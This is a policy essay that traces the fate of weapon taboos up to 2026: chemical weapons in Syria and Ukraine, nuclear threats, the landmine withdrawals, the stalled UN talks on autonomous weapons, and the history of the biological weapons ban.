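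That October, Price wrote that the attack was strengthening the taboo. Both sides in Syria denied using gas, and the outcry was much louder than it had been over Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s. He did not see many governments waiting to copy Assad. He thought the Bush administration had damaged the taboo on torture more than Assad had damaged the taboo on chemical weapons, because many governments might follow the administration's example.

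Assad's later conduct makes this look too hopeful. His government hid part of its arsenal and used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. International investigators later found that it had also dropped chlorine on Douma in April 2018. The United States answered both attacks with air strikes, as Flatoff recounts in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war and attributed about 98 percent of them to the government. Roughly nine in ten of the attacks came after Ghouta. Most involved chlorine, which Syria could keep after joining the convention because every country needs it for ordinary purposes such as treating water.

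Price could answer that Assad never defended using gas, and that chlorine kills far fewer people than sarin. The smaller death toll is a real gain, though it owes much to the threat of air strikes. Other governments' horror at gas did not stop Assad, who thought he was fighting for survival and expected to go unpunished.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, took away Syria's voting rights only in 2021, eight years after Ghouta. It had never done this to a member before, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026).

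Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found a hidden cache that included rockets of the type that hit Ghouta. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (UN Geneva, 2026) reports that Britain's delegate to the Security Council called the find further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world. In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that they identified more suspected equipment in early November.

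The OPCW's council restored Syria's rights by consensus that July (Eyon 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). Syria has detained 18 people suspected of working on Assad's chemical program, including former major generals (The New Arab, *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*). The new leaders evidently expect that renouncing gas will help make their government respectable, which supports Price's view that the stigma is still strong.

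### Bentley's objection

In *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2016), the political scientist Michelle Bentley argues that politicians exploited the taboo to advance policies they wanted for other reasons, and that concentrating on gas made the crisis worse. Bombs, bullets and sieges killed the great majority of the war's victims. Assad could take a red line drawn only at gas to mean that he was free to keep killing people in other ways.

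Price had already answered similar critics in 2013. Conventional weapons had killed about 100,000 people, he wrote, but only the use of gas moved any country to serious action. To prove that the taboo distorted the response, critics would need to show that governments would otherwise have done more about the conventional killing, and Price saw no evidence of that. Charli Carpenter, whose blog post he was criticizing, replied that she was glad governments had reacted to the sarin but still worried that the reaction made conventional atrocities easier to commit.

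Price is probably right that without the taboo, the United States would have done less about Syria. But the 2013 deal also let Obama claim a success and step back from the war, which is close to what Bentley describes. Her evidence that politicians exploited the taboo does not show that it was weak, since they could exploit it only if other people believed in it.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The chemical most often confirmed in Ukraine is CS, a tear gas. The convention lets police use it against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Ukraine accuses Russia of using drones to drop CS grenades into trenches. The gas can force soldiers into the open, where ordinary weapons can kill them.

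The OPCW has confirmed the tear gas CS in samples from the front in Ukraine three times. In November 2024 it reported traces in a grenade and in soil from a trench, and in February 2025 it confirmed the gas in three incidents from October 2024. According to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*, the third report, in June 2025, covered seven samples, including the remains of a drone. The inspectors did not say which side had used the gas, as The Moscow Times (2025) noted of the second report.

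Other governments have blamed Russia. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and imposed sanctions. Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW that it had documented 9,905 incidents and that 2,591 soldiers had sought medical care. By early 2026 its count had passed 12,500, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. These figures come from one side in the war, but if they are roughly right, the use of gas has become routine.

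Russia denies the accusations. On November 25, 2026, its deputy representative at the OPCW, Azar Dzhioev, said the accusers had no convincing evidence and were manipulating facts (Lenta.ru, *Россия ответила на обвинения в применении химоружия*, 2026). He also said that day that Moscow was discussing a visit by OPCW experts to investigate Ukraine's alleged use of toxic chemicals, according to Sputnik's *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026). Russia therefore still treats the use of gas as a serious crime, at least in its accusations against Ukraine.

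The taboo is holding by Price's standard. But denial carries little risk when inspectors can identify a chemical but not the army that dropped it. Tear gas is also the least shocking of the banned weapons. An army that gets used to it may find it easier to move on to chloropicrin, so the taboo could weaken without any attack as shocking as Ghouta.

### Nuclear threats

Russia makes its nuclear threats openly. When President Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he warned outsiders that interfering would bring consequences they had never seen, and a few days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. In September, after Ukraine had recaptured much of the Kharkiv region, he promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and added that this was "not a bluff". Later that month he said that the United States had set a precedent at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He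 seemed to be preparing a justification for using nuclear weapons in advance, whereas Assad never claimed a precedent for the chemical attack on Ghouta.

MacDonald (2022), in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, argues that such threats weaken the taboo without violating it, because they make nuclear use seem like something a leader might reasonably consider. She was somewhat reassured that the United States did not raise its own alert level and that it postponed a missile test Russia might have found provocative.

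Russia's nuclear threats also seem to have partly worked. Fear of escalation was one reason the Biden administration was slow to give Ukraine longer-range weapons. Other nuclear powers may conclude that such threats are useful, and they could make their own without breaking the taboo on use.

Russia has nevertheless fought for years without using a nuclear weapon against an enemy that has none. It abandoned the city of Kherson in November 2022, and Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's own Kursk region in August 2024. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said there had been a genuine risk of nuclear use in autumn 2022. Russia's restraint under this pressure is not clear evidence of a taboo, because the United States had threatened "catastrophic consequences", and Ukraine's scattered troops made poor nuclear targets.

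### Whether the declarations restrained anyone

On January 3, 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They added that nuclear weapons should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war. The joint statement did not stop Putin from making nuclear threats, and he could claim to be following it because he described the threats as deterrence.

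The G20, a group of major economies that includes Russia, went further at its Bali summit that November. Its leaders' declaration, which Russia accepted, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". But Putin had already softened his tone almost three weeks earlier, saying on October 27 that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense, so the declaration came too late to have caused the change.

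Pressure from China is a more likely influence. President Xi Jinping publicly opposed nuclear threats on November 4, and Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, later said he had reason to believe that China had told Russia not to use nuclear weapons. Russia depended on Chinese trade, so it had to consider China's views. The G20 declaration probably helped a little by putting this disapproval on record, which would have made a nuclear strike harder to explain to China and India.

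Its words about threats had no lasting effect. In November 2024 Russia adopted a new doctrine that widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons to include some attacks by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear ally. The doctrine was fairly obviously aimed at Ukraine and its supporters.

### Arms control and testing

Some of the agreements associated with the nuclear taboo also weakened. In 2023, Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning all nuclear tests, pointing out that the United States had never ratified it. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026, without a replacement.

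In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. No country except North Korea had announced a nuclear test explosion since 1998. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin still told officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly carrying out a test explosion in 2020, which China denied.

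New tests would not by themselves show that using nuclear weapons had become acceptable. Tests harm no enemy, and governments carried out hundreds of them while the taboo on using the weapons in war was growing. Trump's reason for testing is more worrying than the tests he described, because a government that justifies its tests by pointing to other countries gives those countries the same excuse. China's denial did less harm to the ban on testing, even if the accusation was true.

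### Leaving the landmine treaty

In summer 2025, five countries bordering Russia openly abandoned a weapon taboo when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 landmine treaty. The last withdrawal took effect in early 2026. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no treaty of this kind had ever lost so many members.

The governments said Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their security. Mines can slow an attacker along a border that a small army cannot fully guard, and Russia never gave them up. Finland plans to spend 100 million euros on a million antipersonnel mines and wants Finnish companies to produce them by 2028, according to Grenada Chronicle's *Finland seeking one million land mines as it eyes Russian threat* (2026). Every conscript will learn to lay mines, though Finland says it will lay them only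 in an emergency, according to *为应对可能与俄爆发的战争，芬兰计划在边境埋设一百万枚地雷* (2026).

Ukraine could not legally leave the treaty, because a member at war has to stay in until the fighting ends. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members rejected this at their meeting that December, since the treaty has no provision for suspension. They expressed only "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

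At least 22 member states, the Red Cross and more than a hundred Nobel laureates objected to the withdrawals, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). But nobody imposed sanctions on the departing countries. The European governments most committed to the treaty were mostly allies of those countries, and some sympathized with their reasons for leaving.

American policy moved in the same direction. President Biden limited the use of antipersonnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2022, then sent some to Ukraine in late 2024 as a "limited exception". In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded Biden's policy. His directive let American commanders decide to use mines anywhere, provided the mines were designed to stop working after a time, though the treaty bans these too.

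Cluster munitions followed a similar course. When reporters asked in February 2022 about Russia's reported use of them, the White House press secretary said it could be a war crime. In July 2023 Biden sent American cluster munitions to Ukraine. He said Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells and had promised not to fire the cluster munitions into cities. He called the decision difficult, so some of the stigma remained. A year later Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the cluster munition treaty, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave.

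### A stigma built in safer times

The countries that left the landmine treaty had joined it when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely. The Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, around the time they entered NATO and the European Union. Finland and Poland joined in 2012. These countries sacrificed little by giving up mines then, and the approval they gained was not enough to keep them in the treaty once they feared an invasion.

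Norway, which had helped lead the original campaign against mines, also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the commitment would make it easier for armies elsewhere to use mines again. Lebanon, which has suffered from mines on its own land for decades, joined the treaty during the same period, although it was far from safe. The stigma seems to have lasted better in countries with their own reasons to maintain it.

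The withdrawals have not yet started a reverse cascade, in which countries leave because others have left. The treaty still had 162 members in November 2026, and the five countries that left all faced the same threat, so they may not have been copying each other. Casualties from landmines and unexploded ordnance reached a five-year high of 6,929 in 2025, mainly because of Myanmar's civil war and the return of Syrians to mined areas (Dominican Republic Post, *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria*, 2026). Finland had not yet bought the mines it plans to buy, so they did not add to the total.

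### Denial and open defense

A denied breach does less damage to a taboo partly because a government that denies having a weapon cannot openly pay for it, teach recruits to use it or sell it to allies. Assad kept his remaining bombs hidden for a decade, and his successors destroyed the 42 that inspectors found within three months, and nobody in Syria defended the weapons. Finland's mines will have a public budget, manufacturers who profit from them and a generation of soldiers trained to lay them, so persuading Finland to give them up again will be much harder.

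A denied attack is no better for its victims than an admitted one. Openness also has some advantages, since Finland gave legal notice of its withdrawal and critics can hold it to its promise not to lay mines in peacetime. Open withdrawal mainly endangers the taboo's future, because other governments can cite Finland's reasons, which they cannot do with Assad's denials.

A country that used a nuclear weapon in war probably could not hide it. It would have to defend the decision in public, as Putin seemed to be preparing to do in 2022. The nuclear taboo's survival would then depend on whether other countries, including the user's friends, accepted the excuse.

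## Autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since 2012 an international movement has sought a treaty to ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest. Campaigners have tried to apply the reasoning behind the landmine treaty, which lost five members during the same period. Most governments say they want new rules, but they have not yet managed to start negotiating a treaty.

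Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic opened the campaign in November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. The same week, the Pentagon issued a directive requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not ban autonomous weapons. A coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and its leaders included veterans of the landmine campaign.

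Members of the CCW, the UN convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers, began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2019 they agreed that the existing laws of war apply to these weapons. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for binding rules. The political scientist Frank Sauer told Defense One (2021) that this was "potentially game-changing", because the ICRC had strongly influenced the bans on blinding lasers and landmines. Later that year, CCW members could not agree to negotiate new laws. In 2023 the ICRC and the UN jointly described the targeting of humans by machines as a moral line that nobody should cross, according to *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (Global Issues, 2023). Secretary-General Guterres hoped for a binding agreement by 2026.

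### What counts as autonomous

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape of a type of tank or the signal of a type of radar. The person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The definition does not require AI, so it includes landmines and ships' guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles.

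The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has been drafting its own definition. Its *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Describing the target in advance does not exempt a weapon. But a government could argue that a weapon falls outside the definition if a person performs just one of the tasks, for example by confirming what the target is. An earlier draft excluded mines, although they plainly met its definition, as Article 36 noted in its *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). Article 36 is the British campaign group that brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013.

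China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that it would have given up almost nothing. The definition covered only weapons that could not be stopped once started and that could learn and expand their own abilities beyond what people expected, and hardly any general would want such a weapon.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a weapon was autonomous when it attacked. A drone that chose its own target leaves the same wreckage as one with a remote pilot, and the same aircraft may operate either way, depending on its software. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones capable of autonomous attack had helped hunt down retreating fighters in Libya the year before. Analysts have disagreed since then about whether the drones chose their own targets.

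### Three proposed limits, and some hard cases

The main proposals are to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and to require meaningful human control over the rest.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to outlaw any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine, which makes it an unusually direct case of grafting. The ICRC's main reason is that the law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers, and it is hard to imagine how a weapon that works from a general profile could reliably recognize them. It also fears that police forces and terrorists would acquire the weapons. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants a similar ban to cover weapons that target people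 in practice, even if nobody designed them to, as Edwards reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026).

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still allow missile defense. But the ban would restrict only what a weapon looks for, so people could still die. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The ban would also allow a weapon that targets tanks and kills their crews, while forbidding one that targets the same soldiers after they climb out. This distinction is sensible because a tank is almost always a lawful target and a person on foot may not be, but it fits less well with the campaign's usual message that machines should never decide who lives and dies.

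Predictability is harder to judge. Loitering munitions circle over an area until they find something to attack, and some, such as Israel's Harpy, look for radar signals and dive at the source. The Harpy's user knows that it will hit a radar but not which one. The result is fairly predictable if it searches a stretch of front line for twenty minutes, but much less so if it searches for hours near a civilian airport. The GGE's draft forbids using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances, so it could permit the short flight and forbid the long one. This makes sense as law, but people can't easily come to see a weapon as disgraceful if it is acceptable on one flight and unlawful on the next.

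To reduce the uncertainty, the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. A weapon aimed at the bus might strike after it has returned to ordinary service. The drafters removed this restriction during the talks. They had also cut a requirement that the weapons' effects be predictable and explainable. Human Rights Watch objected to that cut in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), and a similar requirement was back in the draft by the summer.

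The GGE's version of meaningful human control is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its draft lists ways to achieve this, including limits on the area, duration and number of attacks, a way to switch the weapon off in time, and a rule that the weapon must not significantly change its own mission. Human Rights Watch complained that the draft told governments to ensure control but did not ban weapons that inherently lacked it. Stop Killer Robots also wants users to understand how their weapons work, which its *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls a key part of meaningful control.

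The phrase "meaningful human control" won wide support partly because governments could agree to it without agreeing on what it required. A sailor supervising a ship's defensive gun can switch it off, but may have only seconds to realize that it is firing at the wrong thing. Most of the control comes from deciding beforehand when to turn the gun on and where it may fire. Few people object to that for a gun at sea, but if a decision made hours earlier can count as control, an army could claim the same control over drones it releases over a town.

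None of the three limits works well when a person approves targets that a machine has picked. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a strike. The Israeli military replied that the system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts verified every target. In both accounts a person made the final decision, so the bombs were not autonomous weapons. The ICRC leaves such decision-support tools out of its position paper, and the GGE's draft covers only weapons.

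| Case | Ban on targeting people | Ban on unpredictable weapons | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun that shoots down missiles | Allowed | Usually allowed | Allowed if someone can stop it in time |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Allowed | Depends on where and for how long | Depends on the limits the user sets |
| Drone that searches for soldiers | Forbidden | Hard to justify near civilians | Disputed |
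| Officer approving a machine's target list | Not covered | Not covered | Relevant in principle, but outside the GGE's draft |

### Maven and the school at Minab

The 2026 war with Iran showed how much this gap matters. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone video for objects of interest. The later Maven system, from the software company Palantir, combines many kinds of intelligence and helps officers find and choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but many officers were working at once, and planners had probably selected some targets long before the war.

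One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

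If old intelligence was the cause, officers without AI could have made the same mistake. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and officials blamed outdated maps. But a system that produces targets faster leaves less time for anyone to notice that a building has become a school. If a person approved the strike on Minab, no ban on autonomous weapons would have applied to it, however little thought that person gave the decision.

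### Methods borrowed from other campaigns

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the campaign was copying methods that had worked against landmines and blinding lasers but did not suit autonomous weapons. A landmine is an object that people can picture and that causes a recognizable injury, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any drone, ship or gun, so it is hard to say what a ban would cover. Autonomy is also far more useful to armies than mines or blinding lasers were.

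A person killed by an autonomous drone has the same injuries as one killed by a remotely piloted drone, so campaigners have no equivalent of the landmine campaign's photographs of amputees and have had to rely on imagined victims. In 2017 they released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones kill students. Many people watched it, but it also let opponents dismiss the subject as science fiction.

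Rosert and Sauer also thought campaigners relied too much on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Software might eventually be able to do this, unlike a landmine. They preferred to argue from human dignity, on the grounds that a machine's calculation should not decide who is killed. That objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. They also suggested requiring human control over the use of force instead of banning a category of weapon.

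The campaign has partly moved in this direction, and now asks for duties as well as bans. A duty of human control could in principle cover Maven, which is a strong argument for it. But artillery already kills soldiers whom nobody has individually considered, so anyone making the dignity argument has to explain why using a sensor makes this so much worse. "Insufficient human control" is also unlikely to inspire the kind of disgust that gas does.

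### Norms that armies make by using weapons

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, in a 2018 article and a later book, argue that people who study only campaigns and treaties may miss where the norm is forming. Armies also create norms by designing, testing and using weapons, often with little public discussion. Bode and Huelss's main example is air defense, where armies and navies have automated more of the tracking and shooting since the Cold War, leaving operators to supervise systems that they have neither the time nor the information to question. Governments then treat these systems as normal, and minimal human control comes to seem adequate.

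Autonomous functions in weapons have become ordinary with hardly any declarations like those Eisenhower made when he tried and failed to make nuclear weapons ordinary. If Tannenwald is right that decades of non-use helped turn nuclear restraint into an obligation, decades of routine use could keep restraint on autonomy from becoming one.

Armies mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and supervised by someone who can intervene, as the ICRC points out. A ban on targeting people would turn much of this restraint into law. But the practice is changing. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so engineers have built drones that can finish an attack without a link. A drone that locks on to a target its pilot has already chosen is not autonomous by the ICRC's definition, but the same software brings it closer to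 finding targets on its own. Activists say that armed drones have already chosen targets independently in a few places, though not yet on a large scale (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

### What the public thinks

Most people say they oppose autonomous weapons. In a 2013 survey by Charli Carpenter, 55 percent of Americans opposed them and 26 percent supported them. An Ipsos poll across 28 countries, published in 2021, found 62 percent opposed and 21 percent in favor. In October 2026, a poll for the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for a treaty, found that 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty to "control" the use of AI weapons (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). A treaty to control these weapons is much easier to agree with than a ban.

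Survey experiments suggest that the opposition weakens fairly easily. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries were doing so. In a later experiment, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested whether concerns about accidents, unclear responsibility or the indignity of automated killing explained the opposition. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. The experiment found only limited evidence that concern about dignity mattered.

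These results are a problem for Rosert and Sauer's advice if campaigners need to persuade the public quickly. The public's attitudes also look more like an ordinary judgment about risk than a taboo, since a taboo should persist even when people learn that the weapon works well. But aversion to nuclear weapons was weak in 1945 too, and nobody can infer from today's opinions how people would react to the first well-documented massacre by autonomous drones.

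### The case against a taboo

Some opponents of a ban think autonomous weapons could make war less cruel. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine does not panic, take revenge or need to shoot first to save itself, so it could hold its fire when a frightened soldier would not. American diplomats have similarly argued at the CCW that better sensors and guidance can reduce civilian deaths. If they are right, a strong taboo would lead to more deaths, because a taboo discourages people from weighing such benefits.

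The argument is reasonable for particular tasks, such as missile defense, but weaker as a general case for autonomous weapons. Much of the benefit could come from giving the same sensors to a human operator, and an army that can attack more accurately may also attack far more often. Software can also repeat one mistake across thousands of weapons. Still, campaigners cannot show that machines will always do worse than soldiers, whose own record is not good.

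Opponents also say that existing law is enough, since it already forbids both attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. According to ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert talks, told Reuters that supporters of new rules see gaps in accountability because the law places duties on states and people, not on machines. The ICRC accepts that current law applies but thinks it demands more than users can easily deliver. A commander would have to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. Governments disagree about what this means in practice, which is a good argument for writing it down but not, in itself, for a taboo.

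Military necessity is the hardest objection to answer. A remotely piloted drone is useless once the enemy jams its signal, and no person can direct a thousand drones individually. An army that kept a human in every decision might lose to one that did not. Retired generals said armies could do without landmines, but fewer are likely to say that about autonomous weapons.

### Geneva, November 2026

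The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's review conference that November had to decide what to do next. A UN committee voted on October 29 for a resolution urging the CCW to begin negotiations, with 163 countries in favor and nine abstaining. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted no, Løvold reported. But the resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be a treaty or voluntary guidelines.

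Support for a binding text was smaller but still broad. Stop Killer Robots said before the conference that 130 countries favored one. Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from halfway through the meeting. According to Jurist, that count included states that were only open to the idea. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, the official in charge of the negotiations, proposed two years.

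The United States preferred voluntary guidelines that would largely leave controls to each government, and proposed five more years of talks to produce them, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia also argued that existing law was sufficient, and had earlier insisted that humanitarian concerns be balanced against states' defense interests. China was not among the five countries that opposed the October resolution, which fits its habit of endorsing limits in principle while defining the weapons narrowly.

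Britain had long held that existing law was enough. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Britain did not join the 50 states, including France and Germany, that backed an Irish-led appeal for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain then joined France and Germany in proposing talks that would leave open whether the result would be legally binding. The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding treaty in 2027, even though the draft lacked the ban on targeting people that it considered essential.

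Any one of the CCW's 128 members could block a decision. Magnus Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that favors a treaty, describes the final night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Supporters of a treaty gave up on a "protocol" and settled for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and by 3:30 the draft included neither. The conference adjourned shortly before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

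Under the final text, the experts are to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and members will then decide whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear mandate for a binding treaty. The experts now have a deadline, but Russia or the United States can again block a binding result in 2028.

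If 130 countries is the right figure, about two-thirds of the world's governments support a treaty, twice the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected norms to reach a tipping point. But the countries that matter most have hardly changed their positions. Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as supporters of a landmine ban did. That treaty could set a standard and make autonomous attacks on people more embarrassing. But the 2025 withdrawals from the landmine treaty will make some governments near Russia wary of giving up another weapon that Russia intends to keep.

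### Engineers and companies

Engineers have been among the most active norm entrepreneurs. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons.

Engineers, unlike most campaigners, can refuse to build a weapon. Refusal helped prevent human cloning, but it has worked badly against autonomous weapons because other companies want the business. Palantir became the main contractor for Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

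Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was a harder test, because the government punished the company for refusing. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar safeguards. Anthropic sued in March, and each side won at least one early court ruling.

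The dispute made a limit on autonomous weapons front-page news, and Anthropic risked a good deal of money over it. Amodei said that current AI was not reliable enough to run the weapons, but that they might prove critical to national defense. He did not call them inherently wrong. His objection would disappear if the technology improved, so it is closer to the opinion Rosendorf and colleagues found among the public than to a taboo. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and American forces reportedly kept using Claude.

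### Human control over nuclear launch

Governments have made more progress on a narrower rule, that only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed to this in 2022. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision. Russia had made no equally clear pledge by then.

The rule was easier to agree on because nuclear leaders already wanted it. Few rulers would want to hand the decision to a computer, and Truman kept the bomb from his generals for similar reasons. The rule also concerns one rare decision, while a rule on autonomous weapons would affect thousands of attacks a day. Even so, deterrence pushed the Soviet Union toward automation in the 1980s, when it built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed its leaders. By most accounts, Perimeter still left the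 final step to officers in a bunker.

The Lima statement was political and is hard to verify. It also leaves out the machines that tell leaders whether an attack is under way, so a leader could keep complete control over the launch decision and still launch because of a machine's error. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm because an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him.

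## Biological weapons and AI-assisted design, 1969 to 2026

Biological weapons spread disease or poison people with toxins from living things. They have carried a heavy stigma for decades, whereas campaigners against autonomous weapons have to stigmatize something that armies already use and value. Nearly every government has renounced biological weapons, and none admits to having any. The newer worry is that AI will help people design them. To prevent this, some scientists and officials want to extend the taboo to software, data and laboratory supplies that drug companies also need.

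### Nixon's renunciation

The United States developed biological weapons from the Second World War until November 25, 1969, when President Nixon announced that it would give them up and destroy its stocks. His *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) describes the first full review of the subject in more than fifteen years. Nixon warned that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The country would continue research only for defense, such as work on vaccines.

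Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons in 1969. Many of his advisers thought germs too unreliable for the battlefield, and the United States had nuclear weapons. A cheap way to kill large numbers of people would mostly have helped poorer countries. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying in private that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Stigma also mattered. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger, had lobbied for the decision. The army had also been embarrassed in 1968, when nerve gas from one of its tests in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep.

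The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put the decision into effect, began by requiring officials to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and to refer separately to "The Chemical Warfare Program" and "The Biological Research Program". Nixon was keeping lethal gas for retaliation, and American forces were using tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. Diplomats had been condemning chemical and biological weapons together since 1925, so he needed to separate the two before he could renounce only biological weapons.

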